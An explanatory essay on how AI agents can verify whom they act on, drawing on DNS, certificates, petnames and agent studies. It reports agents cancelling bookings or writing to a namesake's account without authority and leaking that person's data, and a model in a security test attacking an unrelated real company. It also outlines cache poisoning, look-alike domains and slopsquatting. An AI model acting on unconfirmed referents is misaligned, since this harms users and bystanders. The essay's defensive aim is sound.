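# Lessons from internet naming and certificates for AI agents that must verify whom they act on

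## What must be checked before an agent acts on a name

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a browser, a payment service or a database. Its tasks often identify things by name, such as a supplier to pay, a customer's account to delete or a software package to install. The thing a name refers to on a given occasion is its referent, which may be a company, an account, a machine or a file. Tools act on the referent, so if the agent has the wrong one, every step can succeed technically and the result is still a mistake, sometimes an irreversible one.

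Internet software has faced a version of this problem since the 1980s. A browser opening a bank's website also starts from a name, and it must connect to the bank's machine, not a thief's. Engineers have built several mechanisms for this, and attackers have spent decades finding their weak points, so we have a long record of what each one does and fails to do. These mechanisms cover less of an agent's problem than one might expect, mainly because they start working only after somebody has chosen the name.

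### One invoice, four questions

*Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a naming system for agents, describes a company's payment agent that receives an instruction to wire $50,000 to a supplier. An attacker has registered a look-alike domain and holds a valid certificate for it, and the agent must work out whether it is dealing with the supplier. To add to the paper's example, suppose the supplier is a printing firm called Brightwell, the instruction is to pay Brightwell's invoice, and the agent can use its company's supplier records, email and bank.

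An agent must complete four steps before it sends money. Selection is determining which entity the instruction refers to. Resolution is determining that entity's identifier, a string that some system guarantees to be unique within its scope, such as a domain name, an account number or a public key. Authentication is confirming that the party at the other end holds the identifier it presents. Authorization is confirming that the company permits this action on this entity.

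Suppose the agent's only mistake is selecting the wrong company. The supplier records list Brightwell Printing, which sent the invoice, and Brightwell Logistics, and the agent picks Brightwell Logistics. It finds that firm's correct account number, the bank confirms who holds the account, and company policy allows payments of this size to either firm. The $50,000 goes to an honest business that never sent the invoice. Cryptographic checks would not have caught the mistake, because Brightwell Logistics is a real company with real credentials.

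In a resolution error, the agent has the right company in mind but the wrong identifier for it. For example, an email with Brightwell's logo announces a new bank account, and the agent copies the account number into the payment. The account exists, and the thief who holds it can prove ownership. Trusting the look-alike domain is the same kind of error, since the attacker does control it.

Authentication can fail even when the identifier is correct. Suppose an agent takes the correct domain for the supplier Brightwell from its records and connects to it to fetch payment details, but doesn't check that the machine answering controls that domain. Someone on the network path can then answer instead and supply a different account number.

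Finally, the agent may have the right firm, the right account and a genuine connection, and still be wrong to pay Brightwell. The company may have already paid the invoice, or the manager who must approve large sums may not have approved this one.

The order of the checks matters because authentication tests a claim to whichever identifier resolution produced. If resolution produced the wrong identifier, a successful authentication is worthless. It may even do harm, because the payment log then shows a passed check.

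### Keys, signatures and certificates

Most of the internet's authentication methods rely on key pairs. A program generates two large, mathematically related numbers. The owner keeps one, the private key, secret and gives the other, the public key, to anyone who wants it. The owner can use the private key to compute a digital signature for a message, which is a short string that depends on both the key and the message. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature came from the matching private key and that the message has not changed since. If the signature scheme is sound, nobody without the private key has a practical way to produce a signature that passes this check.

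To authenticate somebody remotely, a program sends a fresh random number and asks for a signature on it. A correct signature shows that the other party has the private key at that moment. The number must be fresh, or an eavesdropper could replay an old signature.

A valid signature proves that the signer holds a private key, but it does not show whose key it is. If the forged email to the payment agent had included a public key along with the new bank details, every signature the thief made with the matching private key would have passed. The agent lacks a binding, which is a checkable link between two things, here a name and a public key.

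A certificate supplies that link. It is a file containing a domain name, a public key and an expiry date, signed by a certificate authority (CA), an organisation that vouches for such links. The relying party, meaning whoever acts on the result of the identity check, already has the CA's public key and can test the signature without contacting the CA. The certificate's reliability then depends on the care the CA took before signing, and some CAs have not taken enough. For the most common kind of certificate, the CA uses domain validation, which checks that an applicant controls a domain but not who the applicant is. As Courtney and colleagues point out, the attacker's certificate for the look-alike domain is therefore valid.

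### How names came to have addresses

Machines on the internet find each other by numeric address, so software must first turn a domain name into an address. Mockapetris (1987) recounts in *Domain names* that in the early network, the Network Information Center kept all the mappings in one file, HOSTS.TXT, which every host copied. The traffic needed to distribute a new version grew with the square of the number of hosts, since each added host made the file longer and had to download it. Organisations that ran their own networks had to wait for the Center to edit the file before anyone else could see their changes.

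Mockapetris's earlier *Domain names* (1983) introduced the replacement, the domain name system (DNS). It arranges names in a tree and divides the tree into zones, and each organisation maintains the data for its own zone on its own name servers. A program called a resolver looks up names for everybody else. It queries a server near the top of the tree, which refers it to a server further down, and so on until it reaches one that holds the answer. The resolver then caches the answer for a period that the zone's owner sets, called the time to live, and uses the cached copy to answer any requests during that period.

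The design goals that Mockapetris listed in 1987 include a consistent name space, distributed maintenance, local caching and usefulness to many applications, but not proof that an answer came from the zone's owner. The closest he came was to assume that clients should be able to identify name servers they trust, which does not protect a client if someone else forges the trusted server's reply. He put availability first, writing, "Access to information is more critical than instantaneous updates or guarantees of consistency." That was probably a reasonable priority for a small research network.

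It left the DNS open to forgery. Atkins and Austein (2004), in *Threat Analysis of the Domain Name System (DNS)*, note that a query or a response usually travels whole in a single packet, unsigned and unencrypted. Hubert and van Mook (2009), in *Measures for Making DNS More Resilient against Forged Answers*, set out the four conditions under which a resolver accepts a reply:

- The reply repeats a question that the resolver is currently waiting on.
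- Its ID number matches the one in the question.
- It comes from the network address to which the resolver sent the question.
- It arrives at the address and port (a numbered channel on the machine) from which the question left.

The resolver generally accepts the first reply that meets all four conditions and ignores any that come later. A stranger who guesses well can meet them all.

### Cache poisoning and the 2008 attack

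Getting a resolver to store a forged answer is known as cache poisoning. It is worth an attacker's trouble because the resolver then repeats the forgery to all its users. The main obstacle is the ID number, which has 16 bits and so 65,536 possible values. Hubert and van Mook give the chance of success in one attempt, for a modest number of forged packets, as

P = (D × F) / (N × S × I)

where F is the number of forged packets that arrive before the true reply, D the number of identical questions the resolver has outstanding, N the number of name servers that might be answering, S the number of ports the resolver sends from and I the number of possible IDs. Many resolvers of the time sent everything from one port. With one question outstanding and two name servers, 65,536 forged packets then gave an even chance. The true reply typically arrives within a tenth of a second, so the attacker had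 to send about 650,000 packets a second, or 416 megabits, which by their account was neither common nor scarce in 2006. Patience made it far cheaper. If the attacker could delay the true reply to a full second and keep trying for an hour against a name with a five-minute time to live, 4 megabits a second was enough.

In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way for an attacker who lost the race to try again without waiting for the stored answer's time to live to expire. That wait had seemed to offer some protection. The attacker makes the resolver look up a name that does not exist under the target domain, such as a random string in front of Brightwell's. The resolver has no stored answer for that name, so it must send a query. The attacker then floods it with forged replies carrying different IDs. Each reply contains a referral that gives an address the attacker controls for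 the name servers of the whole Brightwell domain. The referral passes the usual test of relevance because it concerns the domain being queried. If the true reply wins the race, the attacker starts again with another random string. GCVE's *CVE-2008-1447*, an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, identifies both referrals of this kind and too little randomness in IDs and ports as elements of the attack.

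US-CERT's *TA08 190B*, a US government alert, warned that existing tools could reliably poison any domain an attacker chose on most implementations then in use. According to the timeline kept by DNS-OARC, an association of DNS operators and researchers, engineers met at Microsoft in March 2008 to plan a response, and almost all DNS vendors released patches together on July 8. Kaminsky meant to keep the details secret for another month, but they leaked on July 21, and working attack code was public two days later.

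The patches made resolvers send each question from a randomly chosen port. This raises S in the formula from 1 to about 64,000, so the same 65,536 packets succeed about once in 128,000 attempts instead of once in two. CERT Coordination Center's *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (2008) judged that this made the attacks impractical but that ruling them out would require a change to the protocol. An attacker who can see the resolver's traffic does not need to guess. ISC's *Cache poisoning due to weak PRNG* (2025) reported that a weak random number generator in BIND 9, ISC's widely used DNS software, could in some circumstances let an attacker predict both the port and the ID. ISC knew of no attacks that used the flaw.

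### What DNSSEC signs and what DANE adds

ISC called DNSSEC the only full solution to the Kaminsky attack in its 2008 notice, *CVE-2008-1447*. DNSSEC adds digital signatures to DNS answers. Work on it began in 1993, and Atkins and Austein report that the designers wanted it to provide assurance that nobody had altered the data and assurance of where the data came from. The designers treated DNS data as public and did not try to keep it secret.

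With DNSSEC, the owner of a zone signs its records with a private key. The zone above publishes a signed fingerprint of the matching public key, and the chain continues up to the root, whose public key the resolver already has. By following the chain, a resolver can check that a record came from someone with access to the zone's private key, so a forger who guesses the ID and the port still fails. DNSSEC also provides signed proof that a name does not exist, so an attacker cannot hide a record simply by claiming that it does not exist. The signatures do not cover the message header or glue records, the helper addresses that accompany a referral. Most laptops and phones use a resolver that someone else runs, and unless they check signatures themselves, they depend on that resolver and on the connection to it.

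The software that checks signatures is complex enough to contain errors. The Hacker News' *BIND 9 Update Fixes 14 Flaws, Including an Unauthenticated Crash Over DNS-over-HTTPS* (2026) describes two flaws that would let a signature-checking resolver accept a signed record from an unrelated zone as proof. One let an attacker falsely claim that a name does not exist, and the other let an attacker present a signed part of the tree as unsigned and then forge answers for it. Both required a privileged position on the network or a way to inject replies, and ISC knew of no exploitation.

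DNSSEC lets the payment agent check that the address it gets for Brightwell's domain is the one the domain's owner published, but the owner of the look-alike domain can also sign records.

With DANE, a domain's owner publishes its server's key or a fingerprint of its certificate in a DNSSEC-signed record, and a client compares this with what the server presents. In the design of Courtney and colleagues, the record holds a hash of the complete certificate. If a CA wrongly issued a certificate for Brightwell's domain, that certificate alone would not fool the agent, because its fingerprint would not match the record. But DANE depends on DNSSEC, so a client that cannot validate the record's signatures must ignore the record and fall back on the ordinary certificate check.

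### What an HTTPS connection establishes

HTTPS is web traffic inside an encrypted channel, which a protocol called TLS sets up. When someone opens a page, roughly the following happens:

1. The browser takes the domain name from the link or the address bar and gets an address for it from the DNS.
2. It connects to that address and sends the domain name it wants, together with fresh random data.
3. The server sends its certificate, and a signature over the exchange so far that it computes with its private key.
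4. The browser tests that signature with the public key in the certificate. It also confirms that the certificate is for the requested domain, has not expired and leads back to a CA on the browser's list.
5. The two sides agree on temporary secret keys and encrypt the page with them.

The browser has now established that the machine at the other end holds a private key that a CA has bound to the requested domain. This answers the authentication question but none of the other three. It still helps if a poisoned cache sends the browser to an attacker's machine, because the attacker normally has no certificate for the domain and the connection fails. The protection is incomplete because CAs themselves rely on the DNS when they check an applicant. Hubert and van Mook observed that some CAs issued certificates to anyone who could answer a verification email, so a person with temporary control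 of a domain's DNS could divert the email and obtain a genuine certificate.

Selection and resolution happen before step 1. On the web, a person usually does both by typing an address, choosing a search result or following a link, and the browser takes the resulting domain as given. When an agent pays Brightwell, the agent does both. Courtney and colleagues write that their payment agent has no way to tell the impostor from the supplier, which is true if it has only the certificate. An agent that also has Brightwell's domain in its supplier records can compare the two domains and reject the look-alike. A certificate can't settle authorization, because it contains no information about whether the company owes $50,000.

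### Two directions of verification

In an ordinary HTTPS connection, only the server proves its identity. An agent may also have to prove who it is, for instance to a bank, and much current work on agent identity concerns this direction. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) reviewed about 80 sources and compared standards by how they handle authenticating agents, delegating authority to them, issuing their credentials and governing them. They cite figures that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are passwords for software. When agents share a key, a log cannot show which agent did what.

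An agent must also check whom it is about to act on. This is easy to confuse with proving the agent's own identity, since both use keys and certificates. A payment agent can have faultless credentials, and the bank can know exactly which agent it is and which company it acts for, but the agent will still pay Brightwell Logistics. Better credentials for the agent make it easier to say afterwards who sent the money, but do little to stop the money going to the wrong place.

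When there is an agent on each side, the payment agent has to check what Brightwell's invoicing agent proves about itself. Courtney and colleagues use mutual TLS for this, in which both parties present certificates. Once the connection is established, the called agent has the caller's registered name, including its software version, and the caller has the domain of the agent it called. A separate delegation token carries any authorization from a human. The payment agent still has to confirm from another source that the domain belongs to Brightwell, and that this is the Brightwell whose invoice it was told to pay.

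## Choosing the right referent when a name fits several things or none

The instruction to pay Brightwell could go wrong before the agent checked any key or certificate, because two firms share the name. An agent may also act on a name that refers to nothing, because the large language model (LLM) that runs it made the name up. If a stranger then registers the invented name, it refers to that stranger. The newest models handle shared names much better than older ones if their tools give them some sign of a second match.

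### When an agent may act on a name

In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider a user who tells an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. The wording takes for granted that exactly one reservation fits, an assumption linguists call a presupposition. Listeners normally accept a presupposition unless something contradicts it. For an agent, the contradiction may come from a tool, as when a search shows one reservation but gives a match count of two.

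Under the standard that Zhao and colleagues propose, an agent may act only if it has dealt with every claim behind the act in one of three ways:

- It has settled the claim, meaning that what it has observed shows the claim to be true. A search that lists every match and returns one reservation does this.
- It has resolved the claim with the user, by raising the doubt and getting an answer or an explicit go-ahead.
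- It has disclosed the claim while the act can still be undone, for instance by cancelling a reservation it can restore and reporting that a second one matches.

An agent can decide whether a claim is settled by considering every state of the records that could have produced what it saw. The claim is settled if it is true in all of those states, refuted if it is false in all of them, and open otherwise. For example, a count of two refutes the claim that exactly one reservation fits, while a search that returns only the first match leaves that claim open, even if there is just one reservation.

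This rule is strict. If the agent's search returns only the first match, the agent has to ask every time, however unlikely a second Sophia Silva may be. Other researchers weigh the burden of a question against its probable benefit, but Zhao and colleagues deliberately do not. They cite as precedent the American Law Institute's 1958 summary of agency law, under which a human agent who "should realize the possibility of conflicting interpretations" ordinarily has no authority to act. The rule seems right for cancelling flights, but for an agent that runs hundreds of small, cheap errands a day, it would probably produce more questions than anyone would answer carefully.

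### The bound, worked through on two Sophia Silvas

Suppose that in world A the airline has one reservation for a Sophia Silva, numbered FR-5113. In world B it also has FR-5832, for a different Sophia Silva. The search tool returns only the first match and doesn't indicate whether there are others.

In both worlds, the agent's search returns FR-5113. Opening the reservation shows the same route and date, and searching again returns the same result. Every move the agent makes, up to and including the one where it cancels or asks, can depend only on what it has seen so far and on chance, and neither differs between the worlds. An agent that cancels without asking in 80% of runs in world A therefore does so in 80% of runs in world B.

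Zhao and colleagues prove a more general version. Let α be the probability that the agent acts before its first question to the user. Then

|α(A) − α(B)| ≤ TV

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two worlds give to any set of transcripts, each transcript running up to the agent's first act or question. Behind the first-match search, TV is zero. If some stray detail gave the second reservation away in one run in ten, TV would be 0.1, and our agent would still cancel in at least 70% of runs in world B. If the search reports the number of matches, TV can reach 1. The bound then allows an agent that always cancels when there is one reservation and always asks when there are two.

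Added safeguards have the same limit. A warning in the prompt, a program that reviews each call or a second model that checks the first uses only the transcript, which is the same in both worlds. Each therefore reduces how often the agent acts by the same amount in both. If a warning cuts cancellations from 80% to 30% in world B, it does the same in world A, where the extra questions are unnecessary. To tell the worlds apart, the agent needs an answer from the user or a lookup that returns new information.

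### What the agents did with a second match

Zhao and colleagues wrote 16 task templates in 14 domains to test how real models behave. Each template is a single instruction that names a record in a small database. The agent has one tool for searching, one for opening a record by its number and one for an irreversible act. Its standing instructions state only its role. The researchers first tested 36 earlier models from many vendors, running each model 80 times for each kind of search result (five times per template). They then tested three of the newest models on selected conditions. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent acted.

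| What the search returns | Earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 sol | GPT-6 astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One record, the only match | 80 | 100 | 96 | 98 |
| First of two, no sign of the other | 79 | 100 | 93 | 96 |
| First of two, with a note that others may match | 79 | 3 | 14 | 9 |
| First of two, with the limit stated in the tool's description | 84 | 38 | 81 | 68 |
| First of two, with a count of two | 54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
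| Both records | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When nothing indicates that a second record exists, every model acts about as often as it does when there is only one match, as expected from the bound.

The gap between a count and a full list is harder to explain, since either one shows that two records fit. Most of the earlier agents could report the count correctly when asked separately, yet most of those still acted in at least a quarter of runs. Agents acted in 8% of runs when they opened the second record and in 74% when they did not. The agents chose whether to open it, so this may partly reflect which models are cautious anyway. Better evidence comes from changing the reasoning effort of a single model, gpt-oss-120b. Raising it from low to high increased the share of runs in which the model opened the second record from under 10% to over 90%. The share in which it acted when two records fit fell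 below 5%, while it still nearly always acted when only one did.

The three newest models opened the second record in every run that showed a count, and never acted. A vague note also stopped them most of the time, but it stopped them just as often when only one record existed. In those single-record runs, they acted 4%, 13% and 6% of the time. They could not tell the two cases apart because the note was the same in both.

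When the prompt told the earlier agents to do only what the user's words authorize, their rate of acting under a count fell from 54% to 9%. Much of that drop was general reluctance to act. With this instruction, 16 of the 36 agents acted in at most a quarter of runs even when the search listed a single match, and only seven became properly selective.

What the user says about the records also affects whether agents act. In a second set of tasks, the user asks the agent to do something like delete a folder and says the folder is empty, but a count on its record shows one item inside. Among the 27 agents that acted reliably when such a claim was true, adding the false claim cut the rate of acting from 67% to 28%. In the reservation tasks, adding "There is only one" raised the rate from 65% to 78% among 18 reliable agents. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the earlier agents checked claims about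 the record in hand but trusted claims about any other record. If so, the mistake is more likely when a user confidently but wrongly says there is only one Brightwell.

In these runs, the user gives one instruction and never replies. The runs can show that an agent acts before asking, but not whether it would ask a useful question or understand the answer. They also include no earlier conversation or calendar that might help a good assistant work out which Sophia Silva the user means. Either reservation could be the intended one, so 54% is the rate of acting without permission under the standard, and the rate of wrong cancellations would be lower. The third way of meeting the standard was tested only once, in a test in which 13 earlier agents could undo the act. Agents that had held back before now acted more often, but 11 of the 12 that acted under a count told the user about the other match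 in at most half of those runs.

### Two customers with the same name and zip code

Zhao and colleagues then tested whole conversations using tau-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves an online shop's customers, played by another model. One of the agent's tools finds an account by name and zip code and returns the first match. No two of the benchmark's 500 customers share both, so the first match is always the only one. The researchers therefore added a second customer with the same name and zip code as the original customer in each of 87 tasks, and ran 13 earlier agents on them.

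When the namesake came first in the records, the agents changed that person's orders or used their payment method in about a quarter of conversations, mostly without questioning the account. They revealed some of the namesake's data in over 90% of conversations. The newest models were not much better here, since this tool gave them no count of matching records to follow up. Opus 5.5 wrote to the wrong account in 11 of 40 conversations and GPT-6.1 sol in 7 of 40.

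The researchers compared this tool with three alternatives, using a simulated customer who knows their own street address. The figures are percentages of conversations. Where it matters whether the namesake comes before or after the real customer, the figure is the average of both orders.

| Lookup | Wrong-account writes | Leaks of the namesake's data | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No namesake | – | – | 66.0 |
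| First match only | 12.9 | 46.0 | 38.4 |
| Every match | 4.2 | 30.1 | 54.9 |
| Every match, house number partly masked | 0.9 | 7.6 | 64.5 |
| Street check | 0 | 0 | 66.5 |

With the street check, the tool reports that two customers match and returns neither until the agent supplies a street that fits one of them. The two zeros follow from this design when the customer is truthful, so the informative result is that completion did not fall. Masking did nearly as well on wrong writes, but agents read the namesake's street name out to the customer to offer a choice in almost two thirds of the conversations where they could have. The street check only selects an account. Anyone who knows the address can pass it, and Zhao and colleagues note that a real shop would still have to authenticate the customer.

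Asking helps only if the answer distinguishes the candidates. The newest models made 14 of their writes to the wrong account after questioning the account, and ten of those came after a reply that fit both customers. Combining a stricter rule in the shop's policy with a note in the search result overcorrected. Even when no other customer shared the name, the two newest models completed only 2 of 80 tasks, down from 67.

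The collision was artificial, so these rates do not estimate how often shops serve the wrong customer. Zhao and colleagues also surveyed 418 lookup tools, many of them from servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Among the tools from outside the benchmarks that cap their results, about two in five (85) do not indicate when more results exist. In 73 of those cases, the underlying service supplied that information and the tool dropped it. Most of these tools return at least ten records, so two records with the same name would usually both appear, and problems are more likely with very common names.

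### Package names that models invent

Programmers build software from packages, ready-made pieces of code that they install by name from public registries. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can register an unused name, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload. If a model keeps recommending a package that does not exist, an attacker can register that name, upload malicious code and wait for people to install it. This attack got the name slopsquatting in an April 2025 conversation about the registries' logs of failed requests, according to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025). Those logs show which missing packages people keep trying to install, and so which names would be most useful to an attacker.

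Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, made the first large measurement of how often models recommend packages that don't exist. They had 16 models write 576,000 code samples and checked the recommended packages against the registries' lists. Of 2.23 million recommendations, 19.7% named packages that did not exist, including 205,474 different invented names. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source models. The researchers then took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%. Names that recur are useful to an attacker because they make it possible to predict which package the next victim will request.

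Rates for leading models have changed little since. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions were invented. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate and GPT-5.4-mini the highest. The open-weight model in the group, DeepSeek V3.2, was no longer an outlier at 4.8%. The comparison over time is rough because Churilov took names from the code itself, whereas Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked each model to list the packages it needed.

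The figures also depend on the checking method. Churilov's earlier versions gave 4.6% to 6.1%, partly because they counted some correct code as wrong when a Python package had one name in the registry and another inside a program. Checking every name against the live registries in November 2026 removed about a fifth of the names counted as invented.

Small models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, some with under two billion parameters. Giving the models retrieved reference material before they answered lowered the rate to 11.5%. Churilov did not test agents that can look things up either, and an agent that searches the registry first may invent far fewer names.

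Searching for the name isn't enough, though, because, as Spracklen and colleagues point out, a check that the package exists passes as soon as an attacker has registered it. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested models that run on a user's own computer. They found that half of the names their detector flagged were already on PyPI, as low-quality look-alikes of well-known projects, so all of these would have passed an existence check.

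Slopsquatting looks like a real route for attackers, but one they have used little so far. All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 names, and the list of those names was accidentally public for six months. In that time, 25 of the 2,282 invented names, about 1%, were registered. The public names were registered no more often than the rest, but the experiment was small and could have detected only a large effect. At least one of the new packages carried malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. The attack is cheap to try, since Churilov estimates that a search of this size costs about $1,160 in model fees.

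### Web addresses that models invent

Models invent web addresses in much the same way. For its July 2025 report *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, Netcraft, which sells protection against such scams, asked models in the GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands. The answers contained 97 domains, of which 64 belonged to the right brand, 28 were unregistered or inactive, and five belonged to unrelated businesses. Such mix-ups can harm bystanders. In one security test, an AI model attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. Netcraft also found that the search engine Perplexity sent a user who asked for Wells Fargo's login page to a fake one on a free hosting service.

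Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a much larger test in June 2026. It put 685,339 prompts about 913 brands to two small models from 2025 and collected 2.1 million addresses, 37% of which led nowhere. Many prompts assumed a service that might not exist, such as an administrative dashboard for a postal company's marketplace, and the models supplied an address for it anyway. We can therefore infer little from the 37% about ordinary questions. Unit 42's estimate that strangers could register about 250,000 of the invented domains is also hard to reconcile with its own breakdown. Only about 87,600 of the dead addresses were on an unregistered domain, and the rest were missing pages or subdomains of domains that somebody already owned.

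Unit 42's individual cases are more persuasive. On March 8, 2026, its system recorded both models inventing a domain for a national postal service's marketplace. On March 31, a criminal registered that domain and put up a fake shop to steal payment details. In another case, the gap between invention and registration was 51 days. These cases don't prove that the criminals got the names from a model. They could have thought of a brand name followed by "login" or "business" themselves, and in one case the criminal registered the domain 11 months before Unit 42's models produced it. But a user who follows a model's suggestion to such a domain still reaches the criminal's site, wherever the criminal got the name.

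The problem extends to any identifier that strangers can claim. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) describes models writing code that loads files from domains and GitHub accounts that don't exist. Whoever registers one of these controls what the program loads.

### Look-alike names

In a look-alike attack, the referent the user wants exists, but the attacker registers a name close to its own. *ClaimMirage* (2026), a study of how models judge domain names, distinguishes typosquatting, which relies on a misspelling, from combosquatting, which adds words to a brand. If the printing firm owned brightwell.test, registering brightwel.test would be typosquatting and registering brightwell-billing.test would be combosquatting. Combosquatting is harder to spot because nothing is misspelled. *Comprehensive List of User Deception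 Techniques in Emails* (2026) notes that people have trouble judging whether these extended domains belong to the brand, and real companies do use them.

The owner of an address's registrable domain, the part that someone buys, controls everything to the left of it. So pay.brightwell.test belongs to Brightwell, but brightwell.paydesk.test belongs to whoever bought paydesk.test. Models often miss this. *MalURLBench* (2026) tested 12 models on 61,845 addresses disguised through the subdomain, path or parameters, and found high success rates for the attacker.

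An agent that has Brightwell's domain in its supplier records can use a few lines of ordinary code to check whether another domain matches it. Without that record, the agent can fall back on asking a model whether the domain looks genuine.

### Zooko's triangle

Agents would avoid much of this trouble if users gave them identifiers in the first place. People don't, because the safest identifiers are long strings of random-looking characters. Bryce "Zooko" Wilcox described the conflict in *Names* (2001), an essay whose subtitle tells designers to choose two of three properties. The idea now goes by the name Zooko's triangle. The three properties are:

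- Memorable: people can remember the name and use it.
- Secure: an attacker cannot make a lookup return a wrong answer, where some agreed rule about who owns which name defines "wrong".
- Decentralised: no central authority controls the names.

A name can be a hash of a public key, which is a short fingerprint computed from the key. Anyone who receives the key can recompute the fingerprint and check that it matches the name without relying on an authority, but few people could remember such a name. Words are easier to remember, but two printing companies may both want "brightwell", and nothing in the word shows which should have it. Somebody has to decide, or anyone could point the name anywhere. In the domain name system, a hierarchy of registries decides.

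Wilcox wrote, "I didn't prove that it is impossible," and invited readers to show him a counterexample, starting with its rule for who owns a name. The best-known candidate is Namecoin, which records names on a shared ledger like Bitcoin's, so whoever first registers an unused name owns it. *Revisiting Zooko's triangle* credits Namecoin with all three properties but argues that this doesn't really refute Wilcox, because each property is a matter of degree.

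Namecoin would change little for an agent with an invoice to pay. The first person to register "brightwell" might be the printer, the logistics firm or a thief, and the lookup would be secure in Wilcox's sense in all three cases.

Finch (2012) objects that the properties are not independent. A central authority can take a name away and give it to somebody else, which breaks the link between the name and its referent just as an attack would. On this view, a centralised name is never fully secure. Most companies accept that risk with their domains, and for ordinary payments, look-alike names are surely the more pressing worry.

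### Petnames and an agent's address book

Wilcox's essay also suggests keeping the secure identifiers and giving each user a local program that acts only on that user's behalf and translates them into private, readable names, called petnames. The idea came out of the Electric Communities software project and spread mostly by word of mouth until Marc Stiegler, then a visiting researcher at HP Labs, wrote an introduction to it, announced in Financial Cryptography's *Marc Stiegler* (2005). No single name has all three properties, but a key and a petname together do, because the key is secure and needs no authority, and the petname is memorable. Nobody else has to agree to the petname, since it is private.

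In a typical petname system, a new contact's key may arrive with a nickname that the contact chose, which the software treats only as a suggestion. The user picks a petname for the contact, and the software rejects one that is already in use. From then on, the software translates between the petname and the key. It shows a message signed with the stored key under the petname, and a message signed with a key it has not stored as coming from a stranger, whatever name the message carries. An email's display name deserves no more trust than a nickname, because the sender can set it to anything.

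The Spritely Institute's paper *Petnames* says that a phone's contact list already comes close to a petname system, since people tap "Mum" and never look at the number. Tallon, Lemmer-Webber and Farmer (2025), in *Implementation of a Petnames System in an existing chat application*, describe adding petnames to an existing chat program, so using them does not require building new software from scratch. Evidence that petnames protect people is thin. The abstract of Stiegler's paper, quoted on the security writer Bruce Schneier's site in *Petnames* (2006), bases its claim that they are intuitive and effective on "informal experiments".

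An AI agent's address book could work the same way. The entry "Brightwell, printer" would hold the firm's domain, account number and public key, if it has one. The agent would pass only the petname to the payment tool, and ordinary software would fill in the account number, so a number copied from a forged email could not reach the bank. A look-alike domain would match no entry. Software packages could have a similar list, with each approved name tied to a particular project. A name the model invented would not match, even if an attacker had registered it. The rule against duplicate petnames would also help the agent select the right entry, because whoever added a second Brightwell would have to give it a distinguishing name.

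Petnames suit only a limited set of parties that a user deals with repeatedly. A shop's service agent meets thousands of strangers, some with the same name, so the street check is a better model there. Even in a small address book, a user may say just "Brightwell" when there are two. The search then has to return both entries, or at least the number of matches, or the agent will have the same problem as with the two Sophia Silvas. Each entry also has to be correct when it is first made. If the agent copies the details from the first email that mentions Brightwell, and that email is forged, the address book will contain the forger's account number.

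Changes to the address book are the other weak point, since suppliers do sometimes change banks and a forged notice looks much like a real one. If an agent can edit its own address book, whoever writes the emails it reads can persuade it to make a change. It is safer for the agent to propose the change and for a person to confirm it with the supplier, using contact details already in the book. This requires a phone call each time, which seems worthwhile for an entry that will direct every later payment.

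## Certificate authorities, how they vouch for names and how they failed

An address book helps an agent only with parties it already knows. At first contact with anyone else, the agent depends on vouching, in which a relying party that cannot check a binding itself accepts it because someone else has signed it.

On the web, certificate authorities (CAs) vouch for websites' names. Their cryptography has held up well, but CAs have failed through break-ins, skipped checks and delays in admitting problems. Some of these failures endangered websites that had never dealt with the CA at fault.

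### From a signed directory to a list in the browser

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976, imagined that people would look up each other's keys in a public file. But a key does not show whose it is, so an impostor could pass off a key as somebody else's, as *Who Can You Trust?* explains.

*Towards a Practical Public-key Cryptosystem*, Kohnfelder's 1978 bachelor's thesis at MIT, proposed the certificate as a remedy. The keeper of the file would sign each pair of name and key, and the signed pair could then travel by any route, even one an enemy controlled.

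In 1988 an international standard called X.509 gave certificates a common format and let one authority certify another. Its designers meant it for a worldwide directory of people and organisations, which was never built. In the mid-1990s Netscape used the format for SSL, the predecessor of TLS, so that shoppers could send card numbers to the right shop. Its browser came with a built-in list of CAs, so Netscape chose the CAs for all its users, and every CA on the list had equal power to vouch for any site.

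### How software validates a chain

A CA rarely signs website certificates with its most important key, the root key, whose public half is in the browser's list. It uses the root key to certify an intermediate key and signs customers' certificates with that one. If the intermediate key is stolen, the CA can replace it without changing every browser. Brightwell's server therefore sends two certificates, its own and the intermediate's, and the browser does the following:

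1. It looks up who issued Brightwell's certificate, finds the intermediate's certificate, and continues upward until it reaches a root on its list. If it can't reach one, it rejects the certificate.
2. It tests the signature on the intermediate's certificate with the root's public key. It then tests the signature on Brightwell's certificate with the intermediate's public key.
3. It confirms that neither certificate has expired.
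4. It confirms that the intermediate has permission to sign other certificates, and that the chain respects any limits on its length or on the domains it may cover. Brightwell's own certificate carries no such permission, or Brightwell could sign one for a bank. Internet Explorer skipped this check until 2002.
5. It may look for signs that the CA has revoked either certificate, in a published list or by querying the CA's server.
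6. It compares the domain it wanted with the domains in Brightwell's certificate.

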